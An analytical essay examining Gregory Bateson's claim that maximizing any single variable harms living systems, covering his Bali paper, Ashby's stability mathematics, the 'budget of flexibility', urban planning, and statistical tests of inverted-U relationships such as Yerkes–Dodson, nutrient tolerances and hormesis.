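# Maximizing a single variable and the loss of flexibility: Gregory Bateson's argument and its tests

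## What did Bateson mean by optimal rather than maximal values?

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who argued that living things and societies come to harm when they maximize any one quantity. An animal needs calcium, oxygen and warmth, but too much or too little of any of them can kill it. Bateson thought the same was true of almost everything that is good for an organism, and of relationships and societies. The best amount is the *optimal value*. He contrasted it with the maximal value pursued by a gambler or trader, for whom more is always better.

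Bateson was the son of the biologist William Bateson, a founder of genetics. He did his early fieldwork among the Iatmul people of New Guinea. In the later 1930s he and his then wife, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, went to Bali, where, according to Monoskop's *Gregory Bateson*, they carried out an ambitious photography and film project. From 1946 he took part in the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists worked out *cybernetics*, the study of how machines and organisms steer themselves. He later worked on schizophrenia in Palo Alto and with dolphins in Hawaii. His *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) collects his essays, including the one on Bali in which he first set out the argument at length.

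### Feedback and tolerance

A *variable* is any quantity in a system that can change, such as the temperature of a room, the size of a herd or the price of rice. When a room cools below the thermostat's setting, a switch closes and the furnace comes on. When the room warms up, the switch opens and the furnace goes off, which lets the room cool. This loop, in which a change in temperature leads to a change in the opposite direction, is self-correcting *feedback*. If the switch were wired backwards, a warm room would turn the furnace on, and the room would keep getting warmer because the heat would keep the furnace running. This is a *runaway*, which Bateson also called by an older name, a vicious circle.

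In a footnote to the Bali paper, Bateson defines a self-correcting loop as one with at least one link where an increase in one variable causes a decrease in another. Strictly, the loop needs an odd number of such links, since two cancel out. He adds that the same physical loop may correct itself or run away, depending on its load and timing. For example, a thermostat that reacts an hour late will swing the room between too hot and too cold.

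The human body uses sweating and shivering to hold its core temperature near 37 °C, roughly as the thermostat uses a furnace. A person can survive a few degrees of fever or chill, but dies somewhere beyond that in either direction. The values between these two limits are the *tolerance range*. *Homeostasis*, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term, is the use of feedback to keep a variable inside its tolerance range. Core temperature stays steady only because sweating, blood flow to the skin and muscle activity change to compensate.

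### The Bali paper

Bateson had found social life among the Iatmul full of vicious circles. One man's boast drew a bigger boast from his rival, or one man's bullying drew submission, which drew more bullying. He called this *schismogenesis*, and he came to think that people everywhere have some tendency towards it. Then he went to Bali and, by his own account, didn't find it. "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949) describes what he found instead.

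Much of the paper describes Balinese life. A mother teases her child into excitement, but her attention wanders just as the child flings its arms round her neck. Two men who have quarrelled register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative and agree that whichever speaks to the other will pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. Bateson reads this as a way of keeping the hostility at its present level, since nobody tries to make the men friends again. The music lacks the build-up to a climax that a European listener expects. Nobody can compete for rank, because caste and place in the village council are fixed.

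Bateson reports that very few Balinese tried to increase their wealth steadily, and that their neighbours partly disliked these few and partly thought them odd. Most people saved pennies until they had enough for a ceremony, then spent lavishly. He compares this to a *relaxation oscillation*, the engineers' term for a cycle in which something builds up slowly and discharges at once. The village treasury ran on the rule that "the village does not lose", so the village would never sell an animal from its herd for less than it had paid. Bateson points out that this rule sets a lower limit but doesn't require the village to make the treasury as large as possible.

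The evidence consists of what two anthropologists saw and how one of them, Bateson, interpreted it. He is fairly open about its weaknesses. The kingdom of Karangasem conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century, and he concedes that the psychology of warfare must have been very different then. He also found that the Balinese did seem to maximize one simple variable, the fine on anyone who opposed the village. It started small, rose steeply with delay, and jumped to an enormous sum if the offender refused to pay. He passes over another difficulty. When he collected the villagers' talk about old wars, between 1936 and 1939, the Dutch had ruled the whole island for about thirty years and the rajahs had no wars left to fight. The ordinary Balinese phrase for the time before Europeans came was "when the world was steady", which places the steadiness in the past.

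The steady state also had drawbacks for the people who lived in it. Bateson describes rules of language and etiquette so intricate that people constantly worried about making a mistake, and a hierarchy in which they could rise only by the prescribed route.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz also wrote of an absence of climax in Balinese social life, in his 1966 essay *Person, Time, and Conduct in Bali*. But he went on to describe the island's cockfights as contests over status, which is hard to reconcile with a people who had unlearned rivalry. The historian Geoffrey Robinson, in *The Dark Side of Paradise* (1995), traced a long record of political conflict on the island, up to the anti-communist killings of 1965–66, in which roughly 80,000 Balinese died. The lack of climax has thus had some acceptance as a description of manners and ceremony, but Bateson's account of how Balinese society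 as a whole keeps itself steady is much weaker. His general argument about values doesn't depend on Bali, though, because it rests mainly on a comparison between animals and the players of a game.

### Players with one scale of value

The game comes from John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and another regular at the Macy conferences. As Bateson describes them, von Neumann's players care about a single linear scale, in effect money, and are clever enough to solve any problem the game presents. Bateson lists several ways people differ from these players. People learn, and the rules of their games become part of their character. They can go bankrupt for good, or get bored and leave. Their lives have no agreed last move after which everyone settles up and starts afresh. Their values, like those of other mammals, don't lie on a single scale.

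Bateson bases his argument about values on physiology. He writes that calcium "will not replace vitamins" and that an amino acid will not replace oxygen. An animal has to keep its supply of each within tolerable limits rather than try to get as much as it can, since too much may do as much harm as too little. He also doubts whether a mammal's preferences are always *transitive*, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He gives no evidence for that doubt, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

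Bateson then has to explain why so many people behave like von Neumann's players if human beings are mammals, and mammals need many things in limited amounts. Once people recognize a situation as competitive, he says, it *inevitably* reduces their many values to something very simple, like money or prestige, of which more is always better. He cites only one article for this, L. K. Frank's "The Cost of Competition" (1940), and barely describes the mechanism. One possible mechanism is that a contest needs a score, and a competitor who will give up sleep, friends and health for the score tends to beat one who won't. But that doesn't make the reduction inevitable, since plenty of people compete at chess or gardening without giving up the other things they value.

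He then builds a small model. Imagine a number of identical players who compete, and who can go broke and drop out. Add an umpire whose job is to prevent that, and who may change the rules or the odds. The umpire will be in more or less constant conflict with the players, since each player wants to win and the umpire wants everyone to stay in the game. Next, replace the umpire with a village council made up of the players themselves. In council they protect the game, and in daily life they go on trying to beat one another. To get from there to Bali, Bateson adds a last step, in which upbringing and daily custom give people the council's concerns all the time. (He allows that one might then describe the Balinese as maximizing "stability", in a highly metaphorical sense.)

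So far this shows only that an umpire and a maximizer can come into conflict. Bateson wanted to show something stronger, that a complex system cannot last unless something stops its variables from being maximized, and for that he turned to W. Ross Ashby.

### What Ashby had shown

Ashby, an English psychiatrist who became one of the main theorists of cybernetics, published a short note in *Nature* in 1945, "Effect of Controls on Stability". Bateson credits the note with three results: that complex systems persist only if something prevents any variable from being maximized, that a continued increase in any variable must end in irreversible change, and that some variables must stay free to move.

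Ashby did establish that some variables must stay free to move. He works it out in *Design for a Brain* (1952), whose chapter on stability cites the 1945 note. Take three variables, x, y and z, each measured as a distance from its resting value, and let them affect one another like this:

dx/dt = 6x + 5y − 10z

dy/dt = −4x − 3y − z

dz/dt = 4x + 2y − 6z

The left-hand side of each line is the rate at which that variable is changing. This system is stable, so if any of the three variables is disturbed, all of them eventually return to zero. If z is held at zero, the system reduces to dx/dt = 6x + 5y and dy/dt = −4x − 3y, and almost any disturbance grows exponentially. The full system was stable because when x rose, z rose after it and pulled x back down. Bateson gave two illustrations of the same point. A steam-engine governor has two weights that fly outwards as the engine speeds up and so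 close the throttle, and an engineer who clamps the weights loses control of the speed. Similarly, a tightrope walker who is not allowed to move the pole falls off.

This result is useful to Bateson's argument, but it has little to do with maximization. If anything, it shows why "keep each variable within limits" should not be taken to mean "hold each variable still", since holding the wrong one still wrecks the system.

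The other two statements are too strong if taken as theorems about *any* variable, as Ashby's own framework shows. He calls a variable *essential* if pushing it far enough makes the animal go on changing until it has become something very different. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. It is therefore close to true by definition that pushing an essential variable without limit ends in drastic change, but the claim is false for a variable like hair length.

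Irreversible change also does not follow from the equations. In an unstable linear system, such as the one with z clamped, the variables grow forever. Ashby remarks that if someone assembles a thermostat with a part reversed, the theory sets no limit on how hot it will get unless one also considers things like the melting point of its solder. When he wants a breaking point, he assumes one, as in his example of a weight hanging on an elastic strand that snaps beyond a certain length.

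He also used breaking points in a way that doesn't fit Bateson's account well. In his *homeostat*, a machine built from magnets and relays, a variable that crosses its limit trips a switch that rewires the machine at random. If the new wiring is also unstable, the variable crosses its limit again and triggers another rewiring, and this repeats until the machine reaches a stable arrangement. When each new wiring has a probability p of being stable, this takes 1/p tries on average. The homeostat therefore adapts by hitting limits and changing abruptly. Whether an abrupt change counts as damage depends on the system and on what someone wants from it.

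Bateson seems to have taken a vocabulary and one good theorem from Ashby and credited him with more than that. The claim he said Ashby had proved is better treated as a hypothesis about particular systems, because mathematics alone can't determine which variables in a body or a fishery are essential or where their limits lie.

### "No monotone values"

Thirty years after the Bali paper, Bateson restated the argument more briefly and boldly in *Mind and Nature* (1979). Under a heading claiming that there are no monotone "values" in biology, he defines a *monotone value* as one that only increases or only decreases. He says the good things in an organism's life are never monotone, because each has an optimum quantity, above which it becomes toxic and below which the organism is deprived.

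Bateson again uses calcium and oxygen as examples, and adds some from human life. He says people can have too much psychotherapy. A relationship with no conflict is dull and one with too much is toxic, so the desirable amount lies in between. Money is his exception, because people commonly assume that $1,001 is always better than $1,000. But he suggests, without evidence, that money too may become toxic past some point when considered together with the people who own it. He calls the belief that more money is always better "antibiological", but observes that living things can learn it.

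Bateson explains why more should become worse just afterwards, in a fable about a geneticist who breeds a horse twice as long, high and thick as a normal carthorse. The horse weighs eight times as much, but its skin has only four times the area, so it overheats and attendants have to hose it down continuously. Its windpipe and gullet have only four times the cross-sectional area but must serve eight times the body. It can't stand up without a crane. The horse has these problems because its variables grow at different rates, so that raising one exposes a limit in another, and not because size is bad in itself. Bateson's everyday example is traffic, where the number of cars can grow for years with no visible effect until it passes a threshold and the roads jam.

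This argument is better than the list of examples because it gives a reason to expect upper limits wherever one part of a system depends on others that don't keep pace. It doesn't show that every good has such a limit. The heading is broader than the text below it, and too broad, because some values in biology are monotone. For an organism, less lead in the blood is better, all the way down to none. Lead isn't a *good*, so this example doesn't affect Bateson's claim about desired things.

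Bateson also described the goal differently in the two texts. In 1949 he wrote of keeping each supply within tolerable limits, and in 1979 of an optimum quantity. An animal that only has to stay within a range may be equally well off anywhere in it. If there is a single best amount, any departure from it leaves the animal worse off, and finding that amount is itself a maximizing problem. Bateson doesn't seem to have thought the difference important, but it matters when asking whether "optimal, not maximal" is anything more than advice to choose a better objective.

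### Three separate claims

Bateson tends to run several claims together, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

One meaning of Bateson's "optimal" values is that each good has a best amount, past which more of it does harm. Calcium and the size of a horse are both examples.

Another claim is that a surplus of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another. This can be true even where excess does no harm. Extra left shoes are harmless, but they can't make up for a missing right shoe. The claim can also be false where excess does harm. Too much fat or too much sugar is bad for a person, yet within limits either can replace the other as fuel.

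The last claim is that a continued increase in one variable ends in irreversible change. It is the most serious of the three, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Someone who overeats at a wedding has gone well past the best amount but recovers within days. For the claim to hold, the excess has to alter the system so that it can't recover once the pressure is removed, like the elastic strand after it snaps. Ashby could only assume such a breaking point. Bateson later tried to explain it by proposing that a system has a limited budget of flexibility and that each adaptation to stress uses up some of it.

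## How does pushing one variable use up a system's flexibility?

Bateson developed the idea of a budget of flexibility in two papers. The first, "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution" (1963), is about animals. The second, written for an October 1970 conference on New York City, defines *flexibility* as "uncommitted potentiality for change", meaning the changes a system can still make without damage. The first paper is more exact about why meeting one demand makes the next harder to meet. The second applies the idea to societies, where most of its difficulties arise.

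### The giraffe's heart

*Somatic* change is change in an animal's body during its own life, such as a tan or a stronger muscle, that its offspring don't inherit. Bateson imagines an ancestor of the giraffe, a "pregiraffe", born with a mutant gene for a long neck. Its blood has to climb further to reach the head, so its heart and circulation have to change too. The neck gene doesn't produce those changes, so the animal's body has to make them during its life. The animal may also have to adjust its balance organs, spinal discs, posture, the proportions of many muscles and the way it escapes from predators. Only pregiraffes whose bodies can make all these adjustments will survive.

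Bateson argues that these adjustments use up some of the body's capacity to make others. A heart that is already working harder because of the neck has less spare capacity for a sprint or for thin air. A change is lethal when it requires an adjustment the body can't make, and which adjustments the body can make depends on what it is already adjusting to. So the same mutation might be harmless to one animal and fatal to another.

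Even improvements use up flexibility. A better diet rules out stunted growth, and the animal might have needed a small body in some later emergency. But Bateson says that limited flexibility affects the course of evolution only if the animal is living close to its limits. An animal with plenty of flexibility to spare can lose some and carry on.

### Counting the states that remain

Bateson puts the argument in terms of sets. Each demand on an organism restricts it to a subset of the states in which it can be alive, so an organism that faces two demands can only be in a state that belongs to both subsets. He concludes that demands combine by multiplication, whereas spending money is subtraction.

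Suppose there are 1,000 living states, and each of two demands allows 500 of them. If the demands are independent, a state that satisfies the first is no more and no less likely than any other to satisfy the second. Half of the 500 then satisfy both, which leaves 250. If the demands are nested, every state that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so 500 remain and the second demand costs nothing. For example, a stronger heart might serve both a long neck and a fast run. If the demands are opposed, no state satisfies both and the animal dies. Milder demands behave differently:

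| States each demand allows, out of 1,000 | Left if nested | Left if independent | Left if opposed as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 800 | 800 | 640 | 600 |

Two demands that each rule out only 200 states can together rule out at most 400, so they can't kill the animal, however badly they conflict.

So "multiplicative" is strictly true only of independent demands. Bateson mentions the opposed case, where the possibilities drop to zero at once, but he treats it as an extreme form of the same thing. The argument from sets holds for demands of every kind, because adding a condition can never increase the number of states that meet all the conditions. That is very nearly a truism, and it gives no estimate of how many states an animal has to begin with or how much real demands overlap. Bateson admitted that he knew of no evidence on the point. The argument also treats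 all states as equally useful and leaves out whether the animal can get from one to another in time.

This budget differs from a budget of energy because flexibility in one variable can't replace flexibility in another. Bateson explicitly contrasts flexibility with calories and dollars, which are interchangeable, whereas a spare capacity to sweat won't help an animal that needs to pump more blood. Even a well-fed, rested animal can face two demands that no state of its body satisfies. *An introduction to "The role of somatic change in evolution"*, written for a reprint of the paper, obscures this difference by describing adaptation as using up energy or effort.

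Bateson does allow for mixed cases. When several separate mechanisms can each control the same variable, the spare ones may simply add up, as long as trouble in one doesn't spread to the others. These backups are valuable because they are not subject to the fractioning he describes elsewhere.

### Panting at altitude

A system can also regain flexibility. Bateson's example is a man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet, where he starts to pant and his heart races. He can live like this, but he has little capacity left to breathe harder for anything else. The panting stops at once if he comes down the same day, but if he stays, slower changes take over. Eventually he pants only when he exerts himself, so he can use panting for other emergencies again. The slower changes also take longer to wear off when he goes home.

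Breathing keeps increasing over the first days or weeks at altitude. *Elevated carotid body tonic activity contributes to ventilatory acclimatization*, a study of fourteen lowlanders, found that their breathing was still above normal three days after they came down. The heart slows with long exposure, but according to OpenAnesthesia's *Physiologic changes high altitude* it stays faster than at sea level. An acclimatized person has more oxygen in the blood than a newcomer at the same height, partly because he breathes more, so some of his breathing capacity stays in use for as long as he is up there. The example supports the idea that slow changes back up fast ones more strongly than the idea that they restore the fast ones' flexibility.

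Bateson thinks habits work the same way. Someone who meets a new kind of problem has to use insight or trial and error. After enough repetitions a habit takes over, which frees the person's insight for other problems.

Genes can also free up flexibility. If the pregiraffe also got a gene for a big heart, its body would no longer have to work to keep the heart large. The animal could already get blood to its head, so the gene would help by releasing whatever the body had been using to do that. Bateson compares such mutations to the acts of a wise legislator, who mostly writes into law what people already do. He argues that evolution would stop without them, because a run of useful mutations would eventually require a combination of adjustments that no body could make. This goes a little too far, because nested demands can accumulate without using up more flexibility.

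The biologist Conrad Waddington had shown something like this in fruit flies. He first produced a trait by treating the flies, and after he had selected for it over many generations, it appeared for genetic reasons. *Waddington, Bateson, Evolution, and Cybernetics* (2016) says that the 1963 paper is entirely about a dispute between the two men, and that Bateson accepted the laboratory result but denied that the process was general in nature. That denial is hard to reconcile with the 1963 paper, where Bateson writes that in complex animals, mutations that take over a job the body is already doing *must* far outnumber those that start something new.

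In each of these examples, the system regains quick, reversible flexibility by making a change that is harder to undo. A man can stop panting in minutes, but he takes days or weeks to lose his acclimatization, and an animal can't lose a gene at all. This is the closest Bateson comes to explaining why a steady push in one direction might end in irreversible change. In his examples, though, the irreversible change helps. It does harm only if conditions later change and make the old adjustment wrong. Bateson saw this, and he suggests that when a stress keeps changing unpredictably, animals do better to shift control from the genes back to the body's reversible adjustments.

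The paper also contains a second mechanism, which Bateson doesn't separate clearly from the first. To maintain a reversible adjustment, the body has to keep detecting and correcting errors, which ties up some of its pathways for as long as the adjustment lasts. These pathways are also shared. A hormone that helps control one organ affects several others, so controlling the first leaves the body less freedom to control the rest. The body could therefore run short of means of control even when many states would satisfy every demand.

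### A city at its limits

In October 1970 Bateson chaired a five-day conference, "Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City", sponsored by the Wenner-Gren Foundation. One of its aims was to bring ecological theory to planners in the office of New York's mayor, John Lindsay. The magazine Radical Software printed his paper in 1971, and a revised version came out in 1972 as "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization".

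When stress has driven a variable close to one limit of its tolerance range, Bateson calls the system "uptight" in that respect, a word he borrowed from the youth culture of the time. Because variables are linked, others can no longer move in ways that would push that variable over its limit.

In a hypothetical town, the waterworks can deliver at most ten million litres a day. If homes use four million and factories use four million, either can grow. If the town expands until it uses all ten million, neither can grow unless the other shrinks, even though neither is near any limit of its own. Pushing total water use to its maximum has left the town less able to change both its homes and its factories.

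Bateson says little about maximizing in the 1970 paper, which is mostly about stress in general, especially population pressure. He describes how societies adopt courses that bring short-term benefits, become locked into them and then suffer for it, and adds in one sentence that the pattern is "more surely lethal" when people choose those courses to maximize single variables. That sentence isn't in the version that Radical Software printed, so he seems to have added it for the book. He doesn't argue for it separately, though an argument can be drawn from the waterworks example. Someone who maximizes a variable keeps pushing it until something stops it, and what stops it is likely to be a limit.

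Bateson's main example is an overpopulated society that looks for more food, new roads and more houses, all of which move the limits but leave the pressure as it was. He thinks this makes overpopulation more comfortable and leads to worse trouble later. Raising a limit isn't necessarily a mistake, though a new reservoir gives a town only temporary relief if the town is sure to grow until it has used that up too. In another talk in the same book, Bateson warned of a possible world famine "in the immediate future", but food production has since grown faster than population. He also counts the refusal to put up with epidemics and famine, the old checks on population, among the ways in which societies got into this state. If preventing famine can count as a cause of pathology, his theory needs a fuller account of what flexibility is supposed to protect.

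A telephone exchange is most specialized and rigid when so many of its lines are busy that one more call would probably jam it. It is completely flexible when every line is idle, but then it isn't useful to anyone. This may be why Bateson describes flexibility as a *budget*, something to use carefully on changes that are needed.

He follows this example with the remark that the budget is "fractionating", not subtractive. Both descriptions fit the exchange, depending on what one counts. Each call takes one of the hundred lines and leaves the rest, which is subtraction. But each idle line could be used or left alone, so ten idle lines allow 1,024 patterns of use and nine allow 512, and each call halves the number of patterns. Both descriptions are available whenever demands are independent, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. So multiplication isn't what makes flexibility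 different from money. The difference is that a ten-dollar lunch costs ten dollars whatever else the customer has bought, whereas the flexibility a demand uses up depends on which other demands the organism is already meeting. The 1971 version in Radical Software had "multiplicative or fractionating". Bateson cut "multiplicative" for the book, and "fractionating" is the better word because it doesn't commit him to a particular rule for how fast the possibilities shrink.

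### The tightrope walker

A system also needs its flexibility in the right place. Bateson's example is again the tightrope walker, who has to keep moving his arms to stay on the wire.

Here too, Bateson overstated Ashby's result. He wrote in 1963 that fixing the changeable variables of such a system *must* disturb the steady ones. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby claims only that fixing a variable *may* make the rest unstable. In his three equations for x, y and z, fixing z makes x and y run away, fixing x lets y and z settle to rest, and fixing y leaves x and z oscillating forever at a constant amplitude. Which variables must stay free therefore depends on the details of the system, and a variable that usually moves a lot isn't necessarily one of them.

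Bateson also applies the acrobat analogy to law. He says it is easy to write laws about the details of people's behaviour but hard to write laws about the basic principles on which a society depends. In his view, as laws multiply, society becomes like an acrobat who loses the use of his arms but is still free to fall off the wire. Bateson thinks it "at least arguable" that the United States had been drifting this way for a hundred years. He offers no test of this, and it would be hard to devise one without first knowing which variables in American life correspond to the acrobat's arms.

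Bateson adds that an acrobat who is still learning needs a safety net, which gives him the freedom to fall. A society creating a new order may likewise need to loosen things it should later hold steady, so even a correct list of what to hold steady would go out of date.

Bateson tried to say what the flexibility was for in a passage that he dropped from the book. The passage appears in the Radical Software version, where he discusses Richard Sennett's *The Uses of Disorder* (1970), which argues that people grow up better in mixed and disorderly neighbourhoods than in planned suburbs. Bateson sympathizes, but he objects that not every variable should be flexible and that flexibility isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. He thinks the rest of society should stay flexible so that the processes that pass on a culture can stay steady, and he names the family, the school and the church as the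 core institutions. He argues by analogy with the body, which adapts while its reproductive cells stay much the same. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't show that these institutions are the right ones. New Yorkers in 1970 didn't agree about the church the way everyone agrees that an acrobat should stay on the wire.

### Unused freedom

So far the advice seems to be to keep most variables away from their limits, but Bateson adds what he calls a partial converse. If a variable stays too long at a middle value, others will encroach on it until it can't move without disturbing them. Many parts of a society tend to grow into whatever room they find. A few years after a city builds a wide road, for example, people may have moved further out and filled it. *Encroaching flexibility*, a consultant's newsletter, applies the idea to offices where the staff are always busy, and recommends that managers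 not only make free time but also defend it and get people to use it. Its description of office life is recognizable, but it is only anecdotal evidence for Bateson's claim.

Ideas lose flexibility in a similar way. People stop examining an idea they use constantly, and other ideas come to depend on it. Changing it would then mean changing those ideas too. Bateson points out that frequent use doesn't show that an idea is true.

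Bateson proposes either exercising the flexibility or controlling whatever is encroaching on it. Physical exercise keeps a body flexible by temporarily pushing some of its variables to extreme values. Similarly, he suggests that using civil liberties more often might protect them better than relying on laws against those who infringe them.

Pushing a variable towards its limit uses up flexibility, and so does leaving it alone. These claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible partly because exercise takes a variable towards its limit only briefly, while uptightness keeps it there. A runner who raises her pulse for half an hour lets it fall again afterwards, whereas the pregiraffe's heart never gets a rest. Encroachment also fits the argument from sets quite well, since each new thing that depends on a variable staying where it is adds another condition for the system to meet.

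Bateson uses the word "budget" for two kinds of reserve. He compares social flexibility to oil and titanium, and says it should be spent like fat, but he also compares it to physical fitness. People use up oil by burning it, whereas they lose fitness by not using it. A right to assemble is probably more like fitness, and undeveloped land more like oil, so "use it or lose it" is good advice for the right but bad advice for the land. Anyone applying his theory has to know which kind of reserve is at stake, and the paper gives no general way to tell.

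### Who protects the reserve?

Bateson openly accepts that someone has to stop people from using reserves of the second kind. His ecologist has to create flexibility and then prevent the civilization from immediately expanding into it. The ecologist is less tyrannical in trying to increase flexibility than most welfare planners, who tend to add more laws. But his recommendations "must be tyrannical" when he protects flexibility, as when he protects natural resources that can't be replaced.

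Bateson doesn't say who would hold this authority, who would appoint them or how anyone could remove them. The demand is also hard to reconcile with other passages in the same book. In a talk to therapists, he calls unilateral power a myth, because the person in power depends on information from the people he is supposed to control. Even Goebbels, he says, had to find out what Germans were thinking and adjust his propaganda to fit. In testimony to a committee of the Hawaii State Senate in March 1970, he listed the belief that people can have unilateral control over their environment among the false ideas of modern civilization. In the New York paper itself, he insists that planners are part of the ecology for which they plan.

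One can partly reconcile these. A planner who forbids building on a green belt needs to know much less than one who directs the growth of the whole city. A tyranny that only refuses certain uses doesn't require the kind of control that Bateson thought impossible. Still, the planner must decide which land to protect, and the people who might have lived there lose that chance. This raises the question of whose interests the management of a city's flows serves. The architectural theorist Jon Goodbun, who otherwise recommends Bateson to students of cities, remarks in *Gregory Bateson's Ecological Aesthetics* that Bateson never really approached that question.

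In Bateson's model of Bali, custom and upbringing had made the players their own umpire, and in 1970 he hoped for something similar. He thought that education and character formation, not law, should stabilize a society's basic variables. In a section added after the conference, he asks whether the hundreds of people who would carry out a plan over ten to thirty years need to understand the reasons for it, or whether planners should build in incentives that lead them to do the right thing for some other reason. Bateson favors spreading the ideas and says it would be foolish to sacrifice them to sell a plan. But some people will understand the argument for the green belt and still want the houses, and he doesn't address that problem.

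## Is there usually a point past which more is worse?

In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson claimed that every good thing in an organism's life has a best amount, past which more of it does harm. A graph of benefit against amount would then be an *inverted U*, rising to a peak and then falling. Many goods instead bring less and less additional benefit as they increase, or stop adding any, without ever doing harm. Bateson's claim requires a fall, but researchers have often reported one when they had shown only that the curve flattened.

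### How to show a downturn

The mistake usually comes from a standard method, *quadratic regression*, which fits the curve y = a + bx + cx² to data on x and y. If c is clearly negative, the curve is a parabola that peaks at x = −b/2c, and the researcher reports an inverted U. But every parabola turns somewhere, so when the data rise steeply and then level off, the best-fitting parabola may fall where the data don't. For example, the logarithm of x always rises with x, yet the parabola that best fits the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 peaks a little above 80 and then falls.

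Simonsohn (2017) reports in *Two-lines*, a post on a research methods blog, that under realistic conditions this method finds a U shape in logarithmic data every time. The method can also miss a real U shape, however large the sample. The economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum had proposed an earlier remedy in *With or Without U?*, which is to check that the fitted curve really slopes up at one end of the data and down at the other. Simonsohn objects that this check is valid only if the true relationship is a parabola.

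Simonsohn's own test, published in full as *Two Lines* in 2018, replaces the parabola with two straight lines, one fitted to the data below some value of x and the other to the data above it. An inverted U requires the first line to slope up and the second to slope down, with both slopes statistically significant. The lines don't have to meet, since each only estimates the average slope on its side. Most of the work went into choosing where to split the data. Simonsohn and his colleague Leif Nelson had first proposed splitting at the parabola's peak, but this was the worst choice in his simulations. His "Robin Hood" procedure instead moves the split to give the weaker line more statistical strength and the stronger line less. A reader, Yair Heller, then found a case where the test gave about 20% false positives because the data were much noisier on one side, and Simonsohn corrected this by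 using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

Researchers still use the old method. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) re-examines a study of 188 employees who rated how much they used AI at work, from 1 to 7, and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The study reported that creativity peaked at moderate use, but the two-lines test showed no significant downturn (p = .81). About 38% of the employees had scores from 1 up to 2, where creativity rose steeply, and under 10% had scores of 6 or more. The parabola bent down at high use because it was fitted to the steep rise at low use. When Simonsohn removed the low scores and kept all the data from heavy users, the downturn disappeared.

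A test can only detect a downturn within the range of its data, so failing to find one doesn't refute Bateson. This makes the universal version of his claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say the peak lies at a larger amount. Nearly anything would be harmful in a large enough amount, so the claim is informative only if the peak lies at amounts that animals or people actually reach.

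### Forty mice

Psychology's best-known inverted U goes back to *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908). Yerkes and Dodson trained forty "dancing mice", a strain that whirls about, to enter a white box and avoid a black one. A mouse that started into the black box got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it chose correctly for three days in a row, and its score was the number of tests before its errors stopped.

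Yerkes and Dodson first used three strengths of shock, with four mice for each, and made the boxes moderately hard to tell apart. Mice that got the medium shock, about 300 units on their scale, learned in 80 tests on average. Those that got the strong shock, about 500 units, took 155. With the weak shock, about 125 units, only one of the four mice had learned by the twentieth day, when they gave up. They had expected mice to learn faster as the shock got stronger, until it became injurious.

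They then made the boxes easy to tell apart and tried five shock strengths, again with four mice for each. The average number of tests needed to learn fell from 82.5 at the weakest shock to 42.5 at the strongest, with one small rise in between, which they attributed to the small number of animals. Learning did not slow at the strongest shock, and they suspected that the difficulty of the task explained the contradiction. So they made the boxes very hard to tell apart and trained two mice at each of four strengths. This time the mice learned fastest at 195 units, near the weak end.

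So the evidence for a peak comes from twenty mice, and the other twenty, which had the easy task, didn't show one. Yerkes and Dodson believed that a stronger shock would eventually have slowed those mice too, but they didn't want to injure them. They also admitted that they might have missed the best strength in the first set, because they tested only three. If the pattern is real, the best strength of shock depends on the task.

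Textbooks have since turned this into the *Yerkes–Dodson law*, which usually states that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Yerkes and Dodson never measured arousal, and they tested speed of learning rather than performance. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traced how later psychologists replaced the shock with motivation, anxiety or stress, replaced learning with many kinds of performance, and often dropped task difficulty. People may well do worse when very frightened, but the 1908 experiment on mice is poor evidence for it.

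### Nutrients

Nutrition supports Bateson much better. The body needs the element selenium in tiny amounts. In parts of China where the soil had very little, children died of a heart disease that selenium supplements largely prevented. In another part, where the soil had far too much, people lost their hair and nails. In 2000, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that adults get 55 micrograms a day and stay below 400.

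Between those levels the curve is close to flat, because the body excretes more selenium as intake rises. Outside them it drops steeply. This shape fits the "tolerable limits" of Bateson's Bali paper better than the single optimum quantity of *Mind and Nature*. For some nutrients, nobody has found a level above which more is harmful. The same institute set no upper limit for vitamin B12 because it knew of no harm from large amounts.

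### Do small doses of poison help?

*Hormesis* is a beneficial effect of a small dose of something that is harmful in a large dose. If hormesis were general, Bateson's claim would apply even to poisons, and the best amount of radiation, for example, would be more than zero.

The toxicologists Edward Calabrese and Linda Baldwin made the broadest case for hormesis, in which a low dose has the opposite effect to a high one. In 2001 they reported screening 20,285 articles and finding 668 dose-response relationships with enough low doses to judge. They counted 245 of these, or 37%, as hormesis. That is a large share, but only of the few experiments that met their criteria. The opposite effect also isn't necessarily a benefit, even when a trace of weedkiller makes plants grow a little faster. Kristina Thayer and colleagues objected in 2005 that hormesis is a poor basis for public health rules,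 because a dose may help one organ or group of people while harming another.

The dispute matters most for radiation. Regulators assume the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so only a dose of zero adds no risk. The evidence for this is good at high doses but thin at low ones. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in a proposed rule of July 2026, cancer rates among atomic bomb survivors rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays, roughly ten times the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. Below that, the effect is too small to detect, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway.

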